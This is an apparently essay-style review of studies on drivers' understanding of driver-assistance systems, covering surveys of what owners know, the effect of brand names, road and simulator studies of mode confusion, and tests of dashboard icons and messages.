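H is the share of true capabilities that a person accepts, F is the share of false ones, and z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, so that z(50%) is zero. A negative c means a tendency to answer "it can". For ACC, c averaged −0.10 among owners and +0.10 among non-owners. An owner with a c of −0.10 might accept 62% of the true capabilities and 46% of the false ones, while an equally knowledgeable non-owner with a c of +0.10 would accept 54% and 38%. The owner accepts more of the true capabilities because they are more inclined to accept any capability, true or false.

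Participants more often overestimated the systems than underestimated them. They were wrong on 39% to 45% of the items where a mistake meant overestimating the system, compared with less than 25% of the items where it meant underestimating it. For example, 37% of owners and 35% of non-owners thought LKA makes evasive manoeuvres.

DeGuzman and Donmez suggest that owning the car doesn't teach drivers more because they seldom meet the limits, and may not recognise the cause when they do. They cite a survey of Tesla drivers in which 62% had seen Autopilot do something unexpected, but only 14% had seen it happen two or more times. This explanation seems right to me for owners' limited knowledge, but less secure for their tendency to say "it can", since people who already thought highly of ACC may have been more likely to buy it.

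The marking could also have overstated the number of errors. Where a manual left out a common limit, DeGuzman and Donmez assumed the car had it, so they may have marked correct answers wrong for owners of unusually capable cars. Participants also reported their own equipment, so some "non-owners" may have had ACC or LKA without knowing it.

Drivers in China did not do much better. In *Beyond adaptive cruise control and lane centering control*, Huang, He and colleagues (2023) tested 287 users of driver-assistance systems with 49 statements. About half of the users owned Teslas, and 262 were men. They rated their familiarity with the systems at 8.2 out of 10 on average, but only 27 (9%) had a relatively strong mental model of adaptive cruise control and lane centring. The average score was 68.4 for what adaptive cruise control does, 56.2 for lane centring and 56.0 for newer functions such as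 automatic lane changes.

### Older results

The best-known figure in this field, now fairly old, comes from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Vehicle Owners' Experiences with and Reactions to Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2018), which found that only 21% of owners with blind-spot monitoring knew that it can miss vehicles passing at very high speed. The rest were unsure or mistaken. The researchers invited 10,000 registered owners of 2016 and 2017 models with at least three of the functions as standard, and 1,380 replied. Each answered detailed questions about up to three functions.

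Of the owners with automatic emergency braking, 33% did not realise that dirt, ice or snow could block its cameras or sensors. Of those with blind-spot monitoring, 30% at least sometimes relied on it enough to change lanes without looking. At least 9% of owners with blind-spot monitoring both did this and did not know its limit with fast vehicles. This minimum assumes that every owner who knew the limit was among the 30%.

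Results from earlier surveys vary with the question asked. Huang and colleagues list one in which 72% of ACC owners were unaware of some critical limits, and another in which only 17% of respondents answered correctly about ACC. These figures can't establish a trend because both the questions and the cars changed. In *Perceptions and Understanding of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Vehicle Automation* (2026), the foundation describes a project that may help. It runs until mid-2027 and could become the basis of a regular, perhaps annual, survey.

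### What the names suggest

Carmakers have sold continuous steering combined with speed control under at least nine names: Autopilot (Tesla), Super Cruise (GM), BlueCruise (Ford), ProPILOT Assist (Nissan), Driving Assistant Plus (BMW), Traffic Jam Assist (Audi and Acura), Drive Pilot (Mercedes-Benz), Pilot Assist (Polestar) and M-Pilot Assist (Mitsubishi). Some of these systems differ in where they work or whether they allow hands-free driving, but a buyer could not tell how from the names.

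Teoh (2020), in *What's in a name?*, tested what five system names suggest to drivers: Autopilot, Super Cruise, ProPILOT Assist, Driving Assistant Plus and Traffic Jam Assist. In 2018 he ran a nationally representative telephone survey of 2,005 American drivers for IIHS. Each driver heard two random names from the five, without the make of car or any description of the system. According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48% of those who heard "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or less for each of the other names. Six percent thought a nap would be fine with Autopilot, compared with 3% for the others.

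About 800 people answered for each name, so the 15-point gap has a margin of error of roughly five points either way. Respondents were assigned names at random, so differences between the groups probably don't explain the gap. But some respondents had surely heard of Tesla's Autopilot in the news, so the survey measured the combined effect of the name and its reputation. Few respondents had driven a car with such a system.

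A name can also make people too cautious. Super Cruise was the only one of the five systems that did not warn drivers to put their hands back on the wheel (it tracked their gaze instead), yet no more than a third of respondents thought hands-off driving was safe with it. When Mueller and colleagues later surveyed owners, Tesla and Ford drivers were about equally likely to think their system allowed 30 seconds or more without hands. The effect of the name may therefore fade once people use the car, although the two surveys asked different questions of different people.

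The common names recommended by AAA, SAE International and four other organisations help buyers compare cars. If a dealer tells a buyer that ProPILOT Assist is ACC plus lane centring, the buyer can look up both functions and see how they work in another car. But a driver can't learn from the term "lane centring" whether to keep hold of the wheel, and a common term on a specification sheet won't do much to change the impression left by a brand name on the boot lid. Teoh asks makers and regulators to make sure that brand names don't mislead.

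### Why drivers switch functions off

Drivers who switch a function off may still understand it well. In summer 2026, Censuswide polled 1,350 British motorists about their cars' features for Dick Lovett, a dealership group. Carscoops' *One In Five Drivers Switches Off The Safety Tech* reports that 25.9% of owners with adaptive cruise control never turned it on, and another 7% would not know how. Nearly 18% avoided lane-keeping assist and 21.3% disabled automatic emergency braking, and many complained that the systems were too aggressive. Only the 7% clearly reported a lack of knowledge.

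The consumer organisation Which? got higher figures from 1,561 British car owners in January 2025, because it also counted people who switched a function off only some of the time. It found that 46% switched off speed-limit assistance at least sometimes, 42% LKA and 34% automatic emergency braking. Most of those who switched off speed-limit assistance felt they didn't need it, and half of those who switched off LKA found it dangerous, annoying or distracting.

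I would be careful with the 34% figure. Automatic emergency braking is usually on by default in recent cars, so keeping it off takes repeated effort, and it seldom does anything that would make drivers want to do so. Some drivers may have been thinking of a collision warning or another function.

Many complaints are about real faults. Passingham's Which? article, *Is technology ruining new cars?*, describes systems that read an unofficial 5 mph sign as 50 and a three-tonne weight limit as a speed limit of 30. It also describes Eileen, a 75-year-old driver in Greater Manchester whose car corrected her steering when she crossed the centre line to get round parked cars. Explaining LKA to her again would not improve its ability to detect parked cars.

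But sometimes drivers are annoyed by LKA because they don't know how it works. Passingham notes that LKA typically stops correcting when the driver uses the indicator. Someone who moves round parked cars without signalling will feel a tug they could have avoided, and will tell a pollster that LKA is annoying. He also points out that in many cars, switching off ordinary LKA also switches off the emergency version. A driver who switches it off without knowing this gives up more protection than they meant to.

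Other surveys do not separate these cases either. The insurer Tempcover surveyed 2,000 British drivers, and Collision Repair Mag reports that the main reasons for rejecting such functions were anxiety or distraction (nearly 50%), lack of trust (41%) and irritation (30%). Drivers could lack trust because they have a false idea of how the function works or because they have had several bad experiences with it. To tell these apart, a pollster would have to ask what the function did just before the driver switched it off, and whether the driver knew why it did that.

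### What drivers need to know

Researchers disagree about what to teach drivers. The foundation's 2023 team wants education to put the functions' limits first, because knowledge of those limits separated the best-scoring drivers from the worst. Huang and colleagues cite a simulator study that supports this view. When ACC failed to detect an object ahead, drivers with a strong mental model of ACC reacted faster than those with a weak one.

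DeGuzman and Donmez think it is impractical to expect drivers to learn and remember every limit. Their questionnaire alone had 89 items, and they cite evidence that drivers forget limits they have read about but never encountered. They would rather teach people that the systems are fallible and that the driver's role doesn't change. They also describe a test-track study in which 28% of drivers failed to avoid a stationary inflatable car, although they had seen it and the researchers had told them about the system's limits. Many of these drivers had trusted or expected the car to handle it.

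This is good evidence against relying on lists, but it doesn't show that a reminder of responsibility would have worked better. A driver who accepts full responsibility can still wait a second too long because they expect ACC to brake. I think the strongest case for teaching limits is that a few of them, such as trouble with stationary vehicles, change *when* a careful driver should act. That is a reason to teach a short list, which DeGuzman and Donmez could probably accept.

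In July 2026 Economist Enterprise, part of The Economist Group, published a survey of more than 1,000 transport specialists in ten countries. According to Claims Journal's *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds* (2026), 30% named human misunderstanding or misuse of these systems as the leading cause of safety problems, and two-thirds thought advertising overstated what the systems can do. Brembo, a brake maker, paid for the survey, and its head of research called for makers to explain clearly what the systems can and cannot do. The survey recorded specialists' opinions and did not measure what drivers know. The 30% figure also covers both drivers who don't understand the systems and drivers who understand them but misuse them, and these problems need different remedies.

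Mueller and colleagues' results suggest that a car's design can help keep drivers ready to steer. The researchers showed owners a video of their make of car overtaking a pickup and trailer that had just been swerving. Owners of Ford and Nissan cars, where lane centring stays on while the driver steers, were 48% less likely than Tesla and GM owners to say they would have no hands on the wheel. They were also 29% more likely to want to steer to one side. Most owners in all four groups believed that their lane centring stayed on while they steered, so their stated beliefs about the design do not explain the difference. Habits formed while driving might explain it, as might differences between the people who buy each make.

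These results are all questionnaire answers, given by people who had time to think and weren't driving in traffic. Surveys can show which limits drivers don't know and whether owners know more than other people, but not whether a driver who answers correctly will brake in time, or which kind of teaching would help. To find that out, researchers would have to teach one random group the main limits and another the driver's responsibility, then watch both drive some months later. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* reports an experiment with 90 drivers that did part of this. Many of the differences in understanding caused by the information people received persisted after they had driven the car, and some grew.

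## Road and simulator studies of drivers who mistake the active mode

A driver who answers a survey correctly may still lose track of which mode is active when driving in traffic. To test this, researchers have filmed drivers' hands and the dashboard in cars with several modes, and compared what the drivers did and said with what the car was doing. Most of these studies are small, and researchers disagree about how much risky behaviour comes from mode confusion.

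### Switching the automation off by accident

Wilson and colleagues (2020) observed 21 drivers in a partially automated (Level 2) car in ordinary traffic on a public highway, then interviewed them. Drivers often switched the automation off accidentally because they had trouble with the physical controls. Sometimes they kept believing the car was in its automated mode when they were responsible for the driving. The researchers thought that poor cues about mode changes and the current mode had contributed.

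According to Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025), in *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, the drivers Wilson studied often noticed that cruise control had gone on or off from the car's speed rather than from the display. For example, a driver would expect the car to slow down and realise the system was off only when it didn't, by which time the driver already needed to brake. The car also made a sound when the automation went off, but drivers could miss that too.

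Even so, the drivers trusted the car more after the drive than before it. A driver who never notices a disengagement has no reason to trust the car less because of it.

Banks, Eriksson and colleagues had earlier seen the same mistake in a Tesla Model S (*Is partially automated driving, a bad idea?*). Twelve drivers, all with experience of adaptive cruise control (ACC) and lane keeping assistance (LKA), drove it for about 40 minutes on public roads in Warwickshire, with a safety driver beside them. The researchers recorded a mode confusion when a driver said the system was in one mode while it was in another. This happened five times, to four of the drivers, and each time the driver thought Autopilot was on when it was off.

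One driver wanted to see whether Autopilot would leave the main carriageway by itself. The driver signalled, kept both hands hovering near the wheel, and gave it a small nudge that switched Autopilot off. The driver still had both hands off the wheel afterwards, so for a moment nobody was steering and neither was the car. The driver then took hold of the wheel and said, "Don't worry, I had a handle on it." Another driver tried to turn Autopilot on with the stalk and let go of the wheel, then saw from the display that it had not come on.

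Five confusions in about eight hours of driving is roughly one every hour and a half, but this rate doesn't apply to ordinary trips. The videos came from an experiment in which researchers prompted the drivers to switch between manual driving and Autopilot, and each switch gave them another chance to make a mistake. On the other hand, the count leaves out any confusion that a driver never revealed.

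Eleven of the twelve drivers also kept their hands off the wheel for at least a minute, long enough to trigger a visual warning. One of them missed the warning, looked confused when a sound followed 15 seconds later, and took the wheel only when the safety driver intervened. Banks and colleagues describe this as mode confusion too. But although the driver clearly missed the instruction to hold the wheel, they may well have known that Autopilot was on.

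### A hidden driver in the back seat

Few cars on sale offer both Level 2 and conditional automation (Level 3), so researchers often imitate Level 3. In the Wizard-of-Oz method, a hidden person does what the participant believes the car is doing.

Kim and colleagues, from Chalmers University of Technology and Delft University of Technology, used this method with 16 drivers near Gothenburg in September 2022. Each participant sat in the driver's seat of a modified Volvo XC90, with a test leader alongside. One hidden operator in the back could drive the car with concealed controls, and another controlled the dashboard display.

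When the road and traffic were suitable, the display showed that Level 3 was available. The participant held down two buttons on the steering wheel, and the hidden operator began to drive. At the end of the stretch, the display showed a request to take over, and the participant held down the two buttons again to return the car to manual driving. Level 2 was Volvo's Pilot Assist, according to *Mind Over Matter* (Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson, 2025), a conference paper on the same drives. Participants could turn it on with one button, and had to keep their hands on the wheel and supervise it.

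The method lets researchers study a future system in real traffic, but the hidden driver is a competent human, so participants never see the odd errors that software might make. For safety, the researchers also told participants not to brake or steer during Level 3, which removed an obvious way of leaving the mode by accident.

Each drive lasted about 45 minutes, including some 16 minutes in which Level 3 was available. Participants thought aloud while cameras filmed them, and gave an interview of about half an hour afterwards. Kim and colleagues recorded 51 errors:

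| What the driver did | Times | Drivers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switched Level 2 off without meaning to | 6 | 3 |
| Tried to switch Level 3 on where it was unavailable | 19 | 4 or 15 |
| Took hands off the wheel in Level 2 | 11 | 5 |
| Kept hands on the wheel in Level 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Was unsure of the mode after taking over from Level 3 | 3 | 3 |

The paper's table lists 15 drivers who tried to use Level 3 where it was unavailable, but its text gives the number as four. Four is probably right, because the conference paper attributes a broader group of errors, including these attempts, to only five drivers.

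The three drivers who switched Level 2 off by accident had pressed the brake or the accelerator. They eventually saw on the display that it was off, but didn't understand why, and did it again. Practice alone may not correct a mistake if the driver doesn't know what caused it.

After Level 3, by contrast, drivers were confused only at first. The route included eight requests to take over, so the 16 drivers should have had 128 in total. Three drivers were unsure of the mode after their first request, and nobody was after a later one. Two of the three had expected the car to return to Level 2, the mode they had used before Level 3. This mistake is dangerous because the driver may wait for steering help when the car is in manual mode, but these drivers seem to have learned quickly.

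The 11 cases of hands-off driving in Level 2 are harder to interpret. In two, the driver kept their hands hovering by the wheel, apparently to test the system. Kim and colleagues suggest that in the other nine, the driver may have mistaken Level 2 for Level 3, misunderstood the instructions, or carried over a habit from Level 3 while knowing that the mode had changed.

Holding the wheel in Level 3 is unnecessary but harmless. A driver might do it out of distrust, and one participant did it while trying to work out how the two systems differed. Kim and colleagues use "mode confusion" broadly enough to include all these cases, so 12 of the 26 observations they classify under it are of drivers who were more careful than necessary.

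### The same drives, counted again

Novakazi and colleagues analysed the same 16 drivers and found 64 errors. They classified 25 (in eight drivers) as mode confusion and 37 (in five drivers) as errors of commission, meaning that the driver did something wrong or unnecessary. The other two were errors of omission, in which a driver failed to do something the system had requested. When the car prompted these two drivers to take over from Level 3, they adjusted their hands on the wheel instead of pressing the buttons, thinking they hadn't been holding it properly.

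The conference paper argues that most of these errors came from ideas the drivers already had. For each error, the researchers compared the video with the driver's comments at the time and in the interview, and chose one main source. They traced 28 errors to a misunderstanding of what the system was for, 13 to experience with other cars, 12 to expectations formed from things like media reports, and 11 to trust in the system in situations it couldn't handle. One driver, for instance, wanted to use Level 3 in the city because of something they had read about such systems.

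There is good evidence that drivers brought ideas with them, because several said so. It is less clear how much each idea contributed. The researchers acknowledge that the four sources overlap, and a driver who explains an action half an hour later may give a reason that did not matter at the time. The 37 errors of commission also came from only five people, so one driver who erred often could change the ranking.

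Novakazi and colleagues also report that errors persisted with both displays they tried, including one they had designed to be clearer. They counted 19 errors of commission with the older display and 18 with the newer one. But Kim and colleagues, counting from the same drives, found that drivers tried to use Level 3 where it was unavailable 16 times with the older display and three times with the newer one. Errors of commission are a wider category, which may explain the difference. The apparent effect of the display depends heavily on which actions researchers count as errors.

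### Feeling responsible in the wrong mode

A driver can also know which mode is on but misjudge which tasks it leaves to them. Novakazi, Johansson and colleagues studied this in *Who's in charge?* (2020) with 20 drivers in the San Francisco Bay Area in June 2019, again using a Volvo XC90 with a hidden operator. The car offered Level 2 at any time and, in dense traffic, an imitation of Level 4, in which the car does all the driving within set conditions. In Level 4, the steering wheel locked, the central screen offered apps such as YouTube, and drivers had up to a minute to take over when asked.

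Each participant drove for about 90 minutes during rush hour. The researchers then asked participants in interviews whether they had felt in control and responsible in each mode. Only two of the 20 gave answers that matched the intended division of responsibility, in which the driver is responsible in Level 2 and the car in Level 4. The researchers concluded that 10% of participants understood the modes and their responsibility correctly.

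Most of the drivers felt responsible in both modes. They were wrong about Level 4, but that mistake did little more than keep them from relaxing. Ten said they felt responsible in Level 4 because they were in the driver's seat. Feeling less responsible in Level 2 is a greater safety concern. The paper lists two reasons drivers felt this way, each mentioned by one participant: the system was doing the steering, accelerating and braking, and it performed too well to need the driver. Others described Level 2 as sharing control with the car, or even competing with it, but 20 interviews can't show how often such feelings lead drivers to stop supervising.

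Feeling responsible is also different from believing that the car is in a particular mode. Some of the Gothenburg drivers told Novakazi and colleagues that the law would hold them responsible whatever the car was doing, and a driver can believe this while knowing that the car is steering.

### Overreliance instead of confusion

Feldhütter and colleagues used a driving simulator to test whether mode confusion could be explained by proactive interference, in which earlier learning interferes with newer learning. A driver who has just been free to look away in Level 3 might keep looking away in Level 2. If so, a short period of manual driving between the two should help.

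The researchers measured how much 45 drivers looked at the areas that matter for driving, and interviewed them about what they understood. They concluded that visual attention got worse in Level 2 because drivers had come to rely too much on a system that had proved very reliable, not because they had lost track of the mode.

By contrast, Kim and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment by Feldhütter and other colleagues, drivers who alternated between Level 2 and Level 3 made more mode errors than drivers who had only Level 2. Both results could be right if alternating confuses some drivers but most of the looking away has another cause.

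The later experiment took place in a simulator, where nothing can hurt the driver, so people may have looked away from the road more readily than they would from a real one, whatever they believed about the mode. Still, the experiment gives a good reason not to count every glance at a phone as confusion. A clearer display might help a driver who mistakenly thinks Level 3 is on, but a driver who knows that Level 2 is on and trusts it too much already has the information the display would give.

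### After the driver brakes, steers or accelerates

Many of the mistakes on the road began when the driver touched a pedal or the wheel. To find out what people expect in these situations, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2024), in *Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions?*, surveyed 838 drivers online, mostly in the United States and the United Kingdom. For each action, respondents said whether the driver or the car would then mainly control speed, distance and steering. The researchers compared the answers about Level 2 with the owner's manuals of nine cars, each from a different brand:

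| The driver's action | Who controls what next | Respondents who said "the driver" | Brands in which the car's function switches off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brakes | Speed | 87% | 9 of 9 |
| Brakes | Steering | 77% | 5 of 9 |
| Steers | Steering | 94% | 5 of 9 |
| Steers | Speed | 46% | 0 of 9 |
| Accelerates | Speed | 86% | About half |

Respondents were mostly right about speed after braking, which is the same across brands. Steering after braking differs between cars, so no single expectation could be right for all of them. If each respondent had driven one of the nine cars, chosen at random, about 53% would have been right about steering (77% in five cars and 23% in the other four), which is hardly better than chance.

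A driver who expects to steer while the car is still helping may feel an unexpected force at the wheel. It is more dangerous to expect help and get none, because the car may then leave the lane. In the same calculation, about 13% would make this second mistake (23% of the time in five of the nine cars).

More survey respondents expected the car to keep steering after the driver brakes in Level 3 (48%) than in Level 2 (about 23%). Respondents were also divided on whether it would keep steering after the driver accelerates, and 56% thought it would in Level 2 and 59% in Level 3. Very few chose "I don't know" for any question, so most had an expectation even where they disagreed with each other.

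The wording may have distorted some answers. Before the questions, respondents read that some actions or events may disengage the automation, meaning that it turns off. Someone who took this literally would say that the driver controls everything after any action. This could explain part of the 46% who thought that steering ends speed control, which it did in none of the nine cars. The question about who "mainly" steers is also awkward for systems that only assist, because the driver may be doing most of the steering even while the system is on. Only 229 respondents had used both ACC and LKA, so many were describing what they expected of a car they had never driven.

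The survey also asked how to take over from Level 3 when the car requests it. Respondents could choose more than one method; 73% chose putting their hands on the wheel, and only 34% chose pressing a button. In the Gothenburg car, only the buttons worked. The two drivers who adjusted their hands after a takeover request therefore did what most people would expect to work.

#### One touch of the brake

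Suppose a man is driving on a motorway at 108 km/h with ACC and lane centring on. A van moves into the gap ahead, and he brakes lightly for a second. In all nine cars, braking ends automated speed control.

In four of the nine, the steering assistance stays on after the speed control switches off. A driver who thinks the steering assistance has also stopped will steer unaided and may feel the wheel push back a little. A driver who thinks both are still on may notice the car slowing as it coasts on a level road. In traffic that is already slowing, he may not notice that the speed control is off until the van ahead brakes and his own car fails to brake.

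In the other five, the steering help stops too. On a straight road the car keeps going straight for a while, so it feels much the same as before. The difference appears at the next bend. If the bend has a radius of 1,000 metres and the car carries straight on, its distance from the middle of the lane grows as

d = s² / (2R)

where s is the distance travelled since the start of the bend and R is the radius. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has 0.9 metres to spare on each side. It uses this up after about 42 metres, or 1.4 seconds.

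If the driver has his hands on the wheel, he will probably steer round the bend without thinking about modes. More than 99% of respondents said they would keep their hands on the wheel after each of the three actions in Level 2. But people may overestimate how careful they would be, and the drivers in Banks and colleagues' study often let go when Autopilot was on, or when they thought it was. If this driver lets go once the van has moved away, believing that lane centring is still on, he has very little time to find out that it isn't.

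Changing cars adds to the problem. A driver may have learned from years with one car that steering help stays on after a touch of the brake, but this is false for five of the nine.

### What a wrong action can prove

None of the experimenters could observe mode confusion directly, so they inferred what drivers believed from their comments and their hand, eye and pedal movements. *A systematic review of mode awareness measurements for automated driving* distinguishes mode confusion, which is a belief, from mode error, which is an action. A mode error doesn't prove that the driver was confused.

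A driver can misuse an automated mode without being confused about which mode is active. Plum and Shi (2025), in *Raising Awareness for Confusion*, give the example of a driver who answers a text message in Level 2. The driver may believe that the car is in a mode that allows texting, or may know that it isn't and text anyway. Trust, distraction, workload and tolerance of risk can all affect the decision. Correct behavior doesn't prove that a driver knows the mode either, because a confused driver may happen to do the right thing, or a well-designed car may prompt them to do it.

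Whether drivers hold the wheel can be a poor guide to whether they have mistaken the mode, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 people are driving in Level 2, and ten of them think it is Level 3. Eight of those ten take their hands off the wheel. So do 27 of the 90 who know the mode, because they trust the system or are tired of holding on. Of the 35 people with their hands off, only eight, or 23%, are confused about the mode. Two of the 65 people holding the wheel are also confused.

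In *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues asked users of such cars to rate how consistently they knew when the partially automated mode was on. The average was 4.42 out of 5, but a driver who is confused about the mode believes that they know it, and so would also give a high rating. The survey doesn't really contradict the road studies, since people are unlikely to remember mistakes they never noticed.

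Kurpiers, Biebl and colleagues (2020), in *Mode Awareness and Automated Driving*, found no gold standard for measuring mode awareness. They proposed combining a questionnaire about what drivers know with measures of where they look and how they control the car. According to Plum and Shi, Kurpiers and colleagues also distinguish general knowledge of the modes from knowledge of which one is active. A driver can understand the modes well and still misread the display, or may read "Level 2" correctly without knowing what it requires.

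Asking drivers which mode is on and what the car would do can separate explanations for behavior that looks the same on video. Suppose a researcher pauses the simulator while a driver is looking at a phone in Level 2, then asks which mode is on and what would happen if a car ahead braked. A confused driver names Level 3. An overreliant driver names Level 2 and says that the car would certainly cope. A driver who has chosen to take the risk also names Level 2, but admits that they ought to be watching. Some answers won't fit these categories neatly, and researchers can't ask the questions often because doing so may make drivers check the display more.

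Judged this way, the best evidence of mode confusion is cases where a driver's actions and words agree. Good examples are the Tesla driver who said they had "a handle on it" while Autopilot was off and the Gothenburg drivers who said they didn't know which mode they were in. The nine cases in which Gothenburg drivers took their hands completely off the wheel in Level 2 are weaker evidence, unless the driver also said something that showed what they believed about the mode.

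### Small samples and short drives

A single clear recording proves that a mistake can happen with a particular design, which is useful to know before the maker sells the car. Small studies are much worse at showing how common a mistake is. Five of the 16 Gothenburg drivers (31%) took their hands off the wheel in Level 2. Even if the 16 had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would be about 11% to 59%. For the four of 12 Tesla drivers whom Banks and colleagues recorded as confused, it would be about 10% to 65%.

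A small study can also miss a mistake. If 5% of drivers would make a certain error during such a drive, there is a 44% chance (0.95^16) that none of 16 drivers would make it. In a country with a million drivers of such cars, 5% would be 50,000 people.

The drivers weren't randomly selected either. All the Gothenburg drivers regularly used ACC, and researchers had explained both systems to them just before they set off. People who drive an unfamiliar car without an introduction might do worse. Having researchers present probably also made some participants more careful than they would be alone, although others may have experimented more because someone else was monitoring safety.

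Short drives mainly show how people behave while they are still learning the system. The accidental disengagements in Wilson and colleagues' study came early in the drives, and drivers in the Gothenburg study were unsure of the mode only after the first request to take over. Overreliance, by contrast, probably grows as the system keeps working well. A study of less than an hour may therefore overstate how often experienced owners are confused and understate how often they stop paying attention.

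Experience doesn't remove confusion completely, though. Novakazi and colleagues cite the researcher Mica Endsley, who noted several instances of mode confusion during six months with a Level 2 car. Banks and colleagues suggest that continual software updates may partly cause such problems in experienced drivers, because each update can slightly change how the system works.

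## Tests of dashboard messages, lights and sounds

Some drivers in the road studies did not realise the automation had switched off until the car failed to slow down, although the dashboard had shown the change. A notice in a car can make the driver aware that a function exists, show whether it is off, in stand-by or active, signal a change, and make clear what the driver has to do, but few notices do all four. *Mode Awareness Interfaces in Automated Vehicles, Robotics and Aviation*, a literature review, describes notices ranging from an on/off indicator to a statement of the driver's duties, such as "Hands on the wheel."

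Suppose a car shows lane centring as a small steering wheel, white in stand-by and green when active. A driver who has never heard of lane centring may take the icon for a power steering warning. Another may know the function but not which colour means that the car is steering. A driver watching a lorry may miss the change from green to white, and one who sees it may not realise that they now have to steer unaided. If 80% of drivers recognise the icon, 80% of those know the colours, 80% of those notice the change and 80% of those realise that they have to steer, only 41% (0.8⁴) do all four.

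A brighter icon can help drivers perceive a message without helping them understand it. When the Dutch research organisation TNO (2023) developed a questionnaire about how clear dashboard displays are, people's answers fell into two groups, one about perceiving the information and the other about understanding it.

### Colours and symbols in production cars

Cars have no common colour code for the status of automated functions. *The impact of visual user interfaces on drivers’ understanding of driving control* (Kim, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 23 Level 2 displays from 20 brands, a few of them possibly from concept cars. An active function typically appeared in green, blue, white, or green and white together. The technology site Digital Trends reports that a steering-wheel icon in the 2017 Mercedes-Benz E-Class turns green when the steering function is "available". That could mean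 stand-by, whereas green means active in many other cars. The site may have used the word loosely, but a driver could also take the green icon to mean stand-by.

Symbols vary too. Some makers show LKA as a steering wheel with hands on it and others as a bare wheel, which Kim and colleagues point out a driver could take to mean that hands are unnecessary. The international standard has one symbol for keeping a car in its lane, and makers use it for both LKA and lane centring. Using initials instead doesn't solve the problem. In SAE International's *UX work underway to make alphabet soup, control icons easier on drivers* (2024), Ford's customer research lead, Susan Shaw, lists LDW, LKA, LKS, LFA and LCA as initials for lane functions that drivers have to tell apart.

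Carmakers also put the information in different places. The Mercedes C-Class shows the system's status in the instrument panel and in a head-up display, projected into the driver's view of the road. Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, describes this as clear. The Kia EV6 and Tesla's cars show a message and beep when the driver applies too little force to the wheel. Drivers therefore find out only after letting go that they must keep hold of the wheel, unless the display has already shown this in another way.

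### Reading a display without help

Standardising the symbols would help only if drivers understood the standard ones. According to the industry article *ADAS Symbology*, Mickaël Perrier and colleagues found that 38% of participants understood the official symbol for ACC, 41% understood Audi's and 61% understood Mercedes'. The difference between the official symbol and Audi's is too small to mean much, but Mercedes' clearly did better. In the same survey, people who knew little about driver assistance generally found the symbols harder to understand, and many confused the standard LKA symbol with symbols for lane centring.

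In *The Usability of Graphical Symbols and Visual Aids Designed for Driving Automation*, Perrier (2022) tested symbols in a driving simulator and concluded that they can contribute to errors in using the automation. Drivers made fewer errors with symbols that showed what the car was doing in the driver's place and which cues on the road it was using. *The iconography of vehicle automation* (2021), a focus-group study in which people interpreted icons from several cars, calls for new standard symbols. Perrier's results are a good reason to test any new symbols on drivers before adopting them.

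The stand-by state is especially hard to convey. *Exploring User Understanding of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Iconography Using Novel Survey* reports a survey of 838 Volvo owners, who looked at pictures of the instrument panel with parts masked. Novices had trouble recognising that a function was available but not on, or on but not helping at that moment. More experienced users made fewer such errors. People may learn the display by using it, or those who never understood it may have stopped using the function.

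Mueller, Cicchino and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of training and display content on Level 2 driving automation interface*, tested the E-Class display on 80 people. Each person watched videos filmed from the driver's position, then answered questions about what ACC and lane centring had been doing. Half had received a short introduction to the icons. Half saw a simple instrument panel layout and the other half saw a complex one.

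IIHS reports that almost everyone could tell when ACC had changed the car's speed or detected a vehicle. But most people, with or without the introduction, struggled to understand what was happening when the vehicle ahead was still too far away for ACC to detect. Most of those without the introduction also struggled to tell when lane centring was inactive. The introduction helped many people with this, though they often still couldn't explain why lane centring had stopped. The simpler layout did not make lane centring easier to use.

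The hard questions were mostly about something missing from the display. A vehicle ahead can disappear when the car crests a hill, and the lane lines can disappear when the cameras stop detecting the markings. A driver has to remember what was there to notice that it is gone. People in the experiment knew a question would follow each short video, so drivers on a long trip would probably miss more.

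### Adding words to the icon

Kim and colleagues tested whether a written instruction helps. They showed 1,080 people with experience of both ACC and LKA one still picture each of a Level 2 display. The 45 pictures combined three graphics for ACC, five for LKA and three ways of treating the rule about hands:

| Reminder in the picture | Respondents who knew that hands must stay on the wheel |
| --- | --- |
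| None | 82.5% |
| Icon of hands on a wheel | 87.8% |
| The same icon with "Keep hands on steering wheel" | About 94% |

The icon and text together reduced the share of respondents who were wrong or unsure from 17.5% to 6%. However, the survey's introduction had told everyone that Level 2 drivers must keep their hands on the wheel, and most respondents finished the survey in under five minutes. The 82.5% who answered correctly are therefore weak evidence of how many drivers know the rule. The comparison between pictures is more reliable because all the groups had read the same introduction, but the benefit could be larger or smaller for people who hadn't read it.

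The graphics for ACC and LKA did not measurably change what people thought the car was controlling. Every picture also contained the same small ACC and LKA icons, so the test compared styles of graphics and can't show what drivers would understand without any. About 16% thought the car was doing all the steering, and over 18% thought the driver was. The written reminder about hands increased the number who thought the driver was doing all the steering. That is wrong while the car is helping, but it is safer than thinking the car is doing all of it.

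Names on the display can also help. Czupi and Shi (2025), in *Supporting Users’ Understanding of Driving Automation Systems*, tested 37 employees of BASt, the German federal road research institute, none of whom worked in its automotive engineering division. One group watched videos of displays with descriptive names, such as "Assisted Mode" and "Automated Mode", and a short reminder of the driver's role after each system came on. The other group saw marketing-style names, such as "Premium Cruise" and "Ultimate Pilot", and no reminders. Both groups saw the same icons and colours.

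| Share of correct answers | Descriptive names and reminders | Marketing names, no reminders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What role the user has | 73% | 50% |
| Who performs the driving task | 68% | 53% |
| How the user may behave | 68% | 51% |
| Which activities the system allows | 53% | 44% |

The last row covers perhaps the most practical questions, such as whether the driver may watch a film, but the difference there could easily be due to chance. Everyone had just read an explanation of the user's role in each kind of driving, yet even the better group got about a quarter of the questions about that role wrong.

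The experiment tested the names and reminders together, so it can't show how much each contributed. But 15 of the 19 people in the group with descriptive names correctly ordered the icons by level of automation, compared with 8 of 18 in the other group. The names seem to have helped people understand the icons.

### Lights around the driver

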